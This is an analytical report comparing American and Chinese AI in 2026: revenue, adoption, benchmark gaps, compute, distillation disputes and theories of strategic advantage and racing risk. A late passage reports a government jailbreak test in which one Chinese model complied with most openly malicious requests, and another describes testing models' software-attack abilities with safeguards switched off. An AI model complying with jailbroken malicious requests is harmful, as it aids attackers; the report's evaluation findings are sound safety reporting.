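The price in this example is illustrative, and the real difference varies widely between models. Open-weight models distort the comparison further. When an American company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba receives nothing, however much the company uses the model. If the company rents servers from Amazon instead, an American cloud provider receives the income from running a Chinese model.

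American AI revenue also understates the benefit to users, since many pay little or nothing. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That was up from $112 billion the year before and is more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn from customers worldwide.

Even so, a tenfold difference is evidence of a real American lead. Companies usually pay more for a product only if it is better, safer or easier to use than the cheaper alternative. Revenue also pays for the next chips and training runs, while free users add to costs. Low prices explain why Chinese companies have so many users and so little income to spend on expansion.

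The revenue comparison is less useful for judging adoption inside the United States, because some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from use in other countries. They sell worldwide, including to government bodies and state companies in Abu Dhabi.

### Industrial robots

China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 8.6 times as many as the roughly 34,200 installed in the United States. China's share of the world total rose from 51.1% to 54%, according to Stanford HAI, while installations in the United States fell. Chinese factories produce somewhat less than twice as much by value as American ones, so their higher output explains only a small part of the difference.

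Most industrial robots are weak evidence of advanced AI. A typical one is an arm that welds, paints or moves parts by repeating movements an engineer has programmed, which works because the factory puts each part in the same place every time. Carmakers used robots like this for decades before large language models existed. The statistics count a robot with several programmable joints whether or not it can learn or recognise what it is handling, so they measure automation in general.

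Robots that use AI to see and plan can work in less orderly places than older robots, but they need the same motors, joints and sensors. China's large robot industry could therefore help the country deploy AI in factories once the software is good enough. The industry also gives Chinese engineers more places to test that software.

Humanoid robots are more relevant because they usually depend on trained models to balance and handle objects. CNNIC counted more than 400 humanoid products in China in the first half of 2026 and expects output to exceed 100,000 units this year. That averages about 250 units per product, so many of the designs are probably still close to prototypes. Production figures don't measure how many robots do useful work. Xinhua mentions uses in manufacturing, surgery and everyday services but doesn't say how common they are.

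### China's AI Plus policy

China's cabinet issued its AI Plus policy in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy targets 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but these targets are vague enough that officials have considerable freedom to decide whether they have met them.

China is roughly on course to meet the target if it refers to the share of people using generative AI. CNNIC's figure for that share rose from 36.5% in June 2025 to just over 50% in June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 71% at the end of 2027. China has much further to go if the target refers to the share of businesses. The share of larger manufacturers using AI would have to more than double between June 2026 and the end of 2027, and smaller firms are probably further behind.

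It is hard to say how much of this the policy caused. The number of Chinese users doubled in the first half of 2025, from about 249 million to 515 million, before the policy existed. DeepSeek released R1 that January, and Misra and colleagues found that Chinese use rose sharply afterward. Growth then slowed to about 87 million new users in the second half of 2025 and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The policy may have sustained growth, but the largest increase owed more to a popular free product.

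The policy probably matters more in industry, where state companies and local governments can place orders. CNNIC reports that the steel, non-ferrous metals, power and telecoms industries use AI for tasks such as product development, quality inspection and customer service, but it gives no figures on savings or output. Local officials have an incentive to report adoption when Beijing sets a target, and a factory with one camera that checks for defects could count the same as one that has reorganised its production around AI. Costs or defect rates before and after adoption would be far better evidence than the number of adopters.

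### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have had their greatest success abroad among developers. CNNIC's report cites OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers send work to models from many companies. The six most used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese, including models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.AI.

OpenRouter's ranking is good evidence that developers who can easily switch models often choose Chinese ones, but it is poor evidence of world market share. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Customers who compare models on a marketplace are also likely to care more about price than other customers do. The ranking lists models rather than companies, so American companies could have a larger total than their positions suggest if their customers were spread over more models.

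The ranking also leaves out people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves, as Airbnb could do with Qwen. Nobody has to report such use, so it is hard to measure. This probably favours American companies, because their most capable models are generally available only as a paid service.

DeepSeek has gained users in Africa and in countries under sanctions, according to The Decoder. Its chatbot is free and its model is open-weight, so people can use them without paying or asking permission. DeepSeek also has less competition in sanctioned countries because American services are often unavailable there. But the evidence comes from Microsoft, which has limited data from Russia and Iran, so the scale of DeepSeek's use is least certain in those countries, where it should have the greatest advantage.

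Chinese AI companies face little foreign competition at home. More than 90% of Chinese users relied mainly on domestic models in 2025, according to TechNode. American companies are therefore largely shut out of the country with the most users, while Chinese developers can compete in most other places.

Chinese companies earn less from foreign use of their downloadable models than American companies earn from paid services, and they have less control over that use. OpenAI can raise its prices or cut off a customer. Alibaba can stop releasing new versions of Qwen, but it can't take back the ones that companies have already downloaded. Alibaba can still benefit if foreign developers improve its models or build tools around them, and some may later pay for its cloud services.

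## Whether more computing power has produced better models

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but most estimates put its best models only four to eight months ahead. Stanford HAI goes further and concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. That percentage is a poor measure of how far apart the models are, so it is weak evidence that the United States has wasted its 23-to-1 advantage in private investment.

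### What a 2.7% lead means

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

An Elo scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating means very little. Arena could raise or lower every model's rating by 1,000 points without changing any prediction about which model wins. The gap would still be 39 points, but as a percentage it would be 1.6% if the ratings were raised and 8.4% if they were lowered.

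The standard Elo formula converts the difference in points into a predicted share of votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Excluding ties, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. For comparison, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points in May 2023, which meant winning about 73% of the votes. Stanford HAI reports that lead as 15.2%.

A 56% preference is a small lead in conversation, and it may not carry over to harder work. If both models answer a question correctly, people vote based on presentation or taste. Results may also depend on access to training data. Stanford HAI cites an analysis showing that extra data from Arena-style conversations improves a model's results on Arena-derived tests, and that some developers have better access to such data than others.

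Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. But in its own figures for February 2025, when the gap was the smallest it describes, the leading American model was still ahead, with a score of 1,405 to DeepSeek-R1's 1,400.

### Measuring the lead in months

However, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

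A lag in months is easier to interpret than an Elo percentage, but it depends on how the analyst handles the jumps between releases. Suppose American models score 148 in March and 152 in July, and a Chinese model scores 150 in December. The lag is nine months if counted from the March model, five if counted from the July model, and seven if counted from May, when a straight line between the two passes 150. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line.

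Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been eight index points behind closed ones since January 2026, and puts the lag at four months. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The estimates may differ because the frontier has moved faster than usual this year, or because the two methods handle jumps in the index differently.

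The leading open-weight models this year have mostly been Chinese, so their lag behind the best models is a fair guide to China's lag. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates it at 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

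### Government tests of Chinese models

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose had suggested a lag of about two months.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
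| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to 100% in mathematics, so that test can no longer show which is better. The gaps are much wider on the two tests that developers can't train on, and on cybersecurity.

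CAISI combines the results on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. Arena uses nearly the same scale, on which 200 Elo points also roughly triple the odds, but the gap there was only 39 points. The two comparisons cover different models and months, but most of the difference probably arises because one tests models on hard tasks while Arena asks people which answer they like.

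The eight-month estimate has weaknesses. CAISI gives each of five fields equal weight, so a single cybersecurity test makes up a fifth of the result, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that test from a subset of its tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI's chart showed a widening one. In CAISI's favour, it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

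Britain's AI Security Institute has less reason to favor American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
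|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute in NDTV, 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |

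Governments also publish too little for outsiders to follow such a fast-moving field. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### From Kimi K3 to the end of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

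CAISI and the British institute then tested how well Kimi K3 could find ways to attack software. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, it never gained full control of what the program did, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. TechInformed reports that the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, and that their overall estimate for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it rests on one benchmark.

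The best Chinese model in early December is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October. How far it trails the leading model depends heavily on the test. It was three points behind on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, until 27 October, when the company introduced a new version with harder tests, 60% of it based on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap then grew to 12 points, with Kimi at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

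Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests, scoring 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On a similar test built from scientific research, it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Private questions can't leak into training data, so some of the earlier closeness in scores may have come from training on public test questions. The new tasks are also harder, and harder tasks separate models that score similarly on easy ones.

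*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed set of benchmarks can compare models over several years, because each test belongs to a particular era. The jump in the gap from three points to 12 is therefore no evidence that China fell behind in October. The next change is better evidence because the version of the index stayed the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November with a score of 65, while Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That release widened the gap to 18 points, but a good Chinese model could narrow it again.

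The choice of benchmark matters just as much for DeepSeek. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3% behind Anthropic's model on LiveBench, a public benchmark (81.1 against 83.4). A later version of the same model scored 32 on the new Intelligence Index, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### Seven times the compute for a lead of months

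China is much further behind in compute than in models. If American compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world total, a country with one-seventh as much has what the United States had about 20 months ago:

ln 7 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.6 years

Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces China's lag in computing power to about 18 months, still more than twice the lag in CAISI's evaluation. The comparison is rough because individual companies train the models, and American computing power is split between several rival laboratories, each with far less than the national total.

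Spending also doesn't predict model quality among American companies. Meta plans more capital expenditure in 2026 than Goldman Sachs forecasts for the four largest Chinese internet companies combined, yet in March Meta's best model scored 1,335 on Arena, below DeepSeek's 1,424. Stanford HAI attributes Meta's low score to a slowdown in releases. By October, a new Meta model had the top score on one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Meta had the money and chips to recover, but it went about a year without a leading model.

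A shortage of chips can still delay a laboratory's work. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The evidence suggests that a laboratory needs a great deal of compute to stay near the frontier, but that each doubling beyond that point gives it only a fairly small lead.

### How laboratories with fewer chips keep up

Efficient training is part of the answer. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, fixed rules score them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Earlier methods typically needed a second model to judge the answers, which took extra memory and computation.

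Efficiency alone can't keep the gap small, because American companies can also use published methods, and on more chips. But followers gain more from knowing what works, because a competitor that reads the paper can skip the failed attempts the first laboratory made before finding a good technique. Moonshot also improved Kimi K3 without building a larger model. It used much more compute for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from text, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

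The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

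On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it.

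It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K3's weakness in cyber attacks gives the official's view some support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause of that weakness. This would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse to help with cyber attacks and so leave little to copy. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less work into cybersecurity.

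Distillation is a less convincing explanation for why Kimi K3 ranks first in front-end coding, or why K3.1 Pro ranks first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model that only imitates American models' answers shouldn't beat the models that produced them, so Moonshot must have added something of its own. Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories months of work, but it probably doesn't explain all their progress.

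The next year could provide a better test, because Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October and American companies increasingly hide their models' written reasoning. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months, but this is the outlet's own guess. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether less distillation or the November restriction on renting chips caused it.

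### What compute buys when models are close

More computing power improves a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task ($10.04 instead of $0.98). At the lowest setting, it would be well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Higher spending per task explains only part of the American advantage, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27 per task.

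More compute also lets a company serve more customers and respond to them faster. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an average of 56.4 minutes per task in a test of office work by Artificial Analysis (2026), about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. This was partly because Moonshot's service was slower, and partly because the model took many steps and wrote long answers. Customers can avoid Moonshot's servers by running the open-weight model themselves, but few have the equipment. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends a setup with at least 64 AI chips. In September, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on the index.

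More computing power helps research mainly by allowing more experiments. Developers test many ideas at small scale before they commit to a large training run. A laboratory with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, or test the same ideas on models closer to full size, where the results are more reliable.

If two countries had equally good models that needed the same computation per task, the one with seven times the computing power could run seven times as many AI agents at once. If some of those agents helped with AI research, that country could later build better models.

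Rankings of public models probably understate the American lead, because laboratories with spare compute can train strong models and keep them for internal use. RANE (2026) points out that the July rankings that put Kimi K3 near the top did not include Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had not released to the public. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching it, and a company that competes through open-weight releases has less reason to wait.

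## How a lead in AI is said to give strategic advantage

American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, but how much that matters depends on how AI gives a country power. Some analysts expect a lead in computing capacity to grow until nobody can catch up. Others think power comes from using AI throughout the economy, or from supplying it to other countries. Still others think the attempt to get far ahead is the main danger.

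### A small lead that grows

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AI systems will learn to do AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He argues that a country with superintelligence could use billions of AI systems to develop weapons and complete decades of military research in a few years.

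Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The armies were roughly equal in size, but the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided result, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If progress were fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

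A short lag can be worth decades only if progress speeds up enormously. Suppose China reaches each level of capability seven months after the United States, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023. Those seven months are then worth:

- 12 months of progress at the old pace, if AI makes research 1.7 times as fast
- about 15 years, if it makes research 25 times as fast
- about 20 years, if it makes research 34 times as fast

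The factor of 1.7 is an estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from figures by the evaluator METR. The factor of 25 comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which models a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, all as good as the best humans. Progress speeds up much less than a thousandfold because the researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Even in this extreme case, today's lag would amount to less than the Gulf War gap, though a lead of a full year would be enough to match it. Weapons development also needs factories and field tests, so a year of AI progress is not the same as a year of weapons development.

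Forecasts of the speed-up have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their group's scenario of a race between the United States and China. They later raised this to about 75%. By November, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that outcome at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues now expect that 2027 will see an AI researcher so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their record is a reason to doubt any particular date, but the latest evidence makes Aschenbrenner's scenario more likely than it looked in the spring.

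Anthropic's *2028* (2026) bases a policy on the same reasoning. Since more chips allow more experiments, and better models help with the next round of research, Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to become a durable lead in AI. It thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if the country stopped chip smuggling, remote access to chips and the distillation of American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from all three measures, since Chinese laboratories are its competitors. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest too, as he was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, according to a 2024 report in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

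The strongest objection is that a large compute lead has so far produced only a small lead in models. AI Futures Project, which shares Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, gives two reasons. The first is that companies split the compute between them. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put 10% of the world's compute into one national project and the leading American company had 15–20%, a national lead of 5:1 would shrink to between 1.5:1 and 2:1. The second reason is that research secrets leak through published papers, the hiring of researchers and theft. A lead compounds only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and maybe the model itself.

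AI may also be less useful for research than the forecasts assume. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and much less on open-ended ones. They report that in a test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the best AI agents wrote. These findings are compatible with a speed-up of 1.7, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. A speed-up of 25 would probably require AI that can also choose the right questions.

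### Power through wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the spread of a technology matters more than the race to invent it. General-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only once they have spread through many industries, which takes a long time. In his view, the country that trains enough engineers to adapt the technology to ordinary work gains the most, wherever it was invented.

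In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, Ding tests this against an older theory that power goes to the country that dominates a fast-growing new industry. In one of his cases, Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, the older theory credits cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry of the time. Ding told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that the cause was instead the slower spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy, which France and the Netherlands could not match. Drezner (2025), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on Ding's book of that name, explains the role of Britain's trade associations, which supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

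Japan's experience in the late twentieth century is a closer parallel to the present. Japanese companies were highly innovative, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it had more software engineers and computer scientists and spread computers more widely through its workforce.

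In Ding's theory, the number of people who can build AI into a firm's work matters more than the number who use a chatbot. By that standard, the UAE gains little from ranking first in adoption, since its employers' demand for AI skills is only slightly above the American level. Whether the theory favours China is also unclear, because nobody has good figures on how deeply Chinese firms use AI.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations. AI may find a promising drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how regulators could make trials faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by two of them, says AI will take decades to transform the economy. If so, a seven-month lead is a minor advantage. China could stay seven months behind in models permanently and still gain more from them if its firms took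 ten years to reorganise around AI and American firms took fifteen.

Some uses of AI don't have to wait for the rest of the economy, though. Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, a few hundred government hackers could have used it before anyone else fixed the flaws. Ding's three cases also come from times when people had to do all the adapting, whereas AI may speed up its own adoption. His argument is more convincing for long-run economic strength than for cyberattacks or intelligence work, where a lead of months can matter.

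### Supplying other countries

The American government argues mainly that a lead in AI gives strategic advantage through the customers it attracts. In the foreword to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan says that the United States should turn its lead in data centres, hardware and models into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping its adversaries from benefiting.

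Exports are the main tool. According to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry to offer allies packages that combine chips, models, software, applications and technical standards. The White House issued an executive order on these exports alongside the plan. In the White House announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was that "the world continues to run on American technology".

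Supplying AI to other countries brings power only if those customers find it hard to leave. There is some reason to think they would, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI models need frequent updates, so a country running an American model in its own data centre would fall behind if the supplier cut it off. The natural measure of this power is America's share of the chips and models that other countries use. Good data on that share are scarce, and domestic investment is a poor guide to it.

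Nvidia uses similar reasoning to argue for selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will write their software for Huawei's, and that Huawei will then become a stronger competitor everywhere. Anthropic also wants to keep Huawei out of foreign markets but opposes the sales, arguing that if Chinese companies could fill their data centres with American chips, Huawei would have more of its own to export. It cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would help enormously and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. If the executive is right, chip sales would earn Nvidia a lot of money but would not keep China dependent on American chips for long.

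More broadly, a supplier loses influence by using it. Customers who see the United States cut off others, or change its rules every few months, have a reason to keep a Chinese alternative available. They can already get Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once downloaded. American influence is therefore greatest over buyers who need the best chips and much weaker over those who need a cheap model that works well enough.

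### A lead shared among democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should build up AI together with other democracies. They expect countries with a lot of compute to have more say over safety rules and military uses. Governments that host data centres can tax them, inspect them and decide who may use them. Even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country or bloc some of the influence that oil exporters have, if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

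They prefer democracies partly for safety reasons. Authoritarian governments tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster, and AI could help them watch and control their people more cheaply. They also think a close race would push democracies to cut corners. They therefore want democracies to build faster relative to their rivals, and don't call for the whole world to speed up.

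The proposed coalition is a loose network that would include rich democracies such as Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union, and ideally India. It would work with the six Gulf monarchies but not rely on them, because they have ties to China, are at risk of attack, and together generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

Allies add little to the American lead in installed chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of advanced AI compute at under 5%, compared with about 75% for the United States. Allies mainly add electricity, capital, chip-making equipment and minerals. In 2024, China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. A coalition of the United States, its allies and India generated nearly three times as much as the United States alone, or about a fifth more than China. Without India,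 which generates about 0.4 times as much as the United States, the coalition would be roughly level with China.

Anthropic's figures offer some support for the claim about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the test result reflects how companies trained particular models. A young company short of chips may spend less on safeguards under any political system, and a Chinese regulator could require more.

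A bigger problem for the coalition is that its members have to trust one another. The plan depends on Washington letting its companies build in allied countries, but in November Trump threatened to tax companies that do. Allied governments could also reasonably ask what say they would get over models that American companies own.

### Doubts about the race

The case for hurrying is weaker if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. Chan's testimony to Congress and the adoption targets of China's AI Plus policy suggest that it isn't. Aschenbrenner said he did not know the Communist Party's intentions, and wrote about what would happen "if and when" it recognized the technology's importance.

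The safest reading of this evidence is that China's leaders want to be strong in AI but have not organised the country around building superintelligence as fast as possible. The evidence isn't conclusive. Some Chinese laboratories do want to build general intelligence, and China's leaders could change their minds quickly if American systems began to do most AI research. Public statements also reveal little about military programmes.

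Anthropic wants the United States to win and often calls the competition a race, but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over the best models, domestic adoption, world markets and political stability as AI changes the economy. On that view, losing the lead for a few months would set a country back, but it could recover.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raise another objection to the race. They argue that a country close to dominance would give its rivals a strong reason to sabotage it. Rivals could disrupt a training run by hacking, or bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and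 think it could deter every country from seeking dominance.

Aschenbrenner expects the same temptation to attack. He proposes that the United States get so far ahead that China sees it can't win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. But China has the most reason to attack when it sees that it will lose, so his plan depends on China trusting the offer.

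Deterrence by sabotage has weaknesses too. Data centres are large and fragile targets, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed, but outsiders cannot see a better training method. A government might strike too late or attack a project that was never close to success, and either mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

### A model of safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make AI development more dangerous. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

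A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know all of this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.1, which B can beat with any safety level just under 0.4. B has two options:

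- **Overtake A.** B wins and succeeds with a probability of almost 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to B.
- **Let A win.** A succeeds with a probability of 0.7, which is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28 to B.

B will therefore overtake. To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety, *s*, until B gains nothing by overtaking:

*s* − 0.3 = *s* × (1 − 0.6), so *s* = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

A still wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, A's safety would fall to 0.17. With a lead of 0.6 or more, A could be completely safe.

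Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster: capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster: capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their position. A team without that knowledge has no reason to take an extreme risk, whereas teams that know they are nearly level cut their precautions heavily. Compared with knowing only their own capability, also knowing the rival's raises the risk in the first column but lowers it in the second, where teams are less hostile and cutting precautions matters more than skill. When capabilities are known, adding teams raises the risk. In the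 first column, having five teams would raise the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

These are averages over all possible gaps, so information isn't always harmful. A leader that learns its lead is large can be more careful. Wrong information can be worse than none. If A thought its lead was 0.1 when it was 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.17, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 83%. If A instead thought its lead was 0.5, it would choose 0.83. B could then overtake with a safety level of about 0.53, so A would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would be about 47%. In this example, overestimating a rival's progress is far more dangerous than underestimating it.

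### Whether a large lead buys time for caution

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues all say that a larger lead over China would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner says that a two-month lead, unlike a two-year one, would leave no margin for safety. He wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months to check that its systems are under control. In the model, too, the leader's safety rises with its lead.

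Estimates put China four to eight months behind, so a six-month pause would leave American companies somewhere between two months behind and two months ahead if China kept going at the same pace. If they started with a lead of 12 to 24 months, they would still be 6 to 18 months ahead after the pause. The argument is therefore much stronger for the lead that Anthropic hopes for than for the current one.

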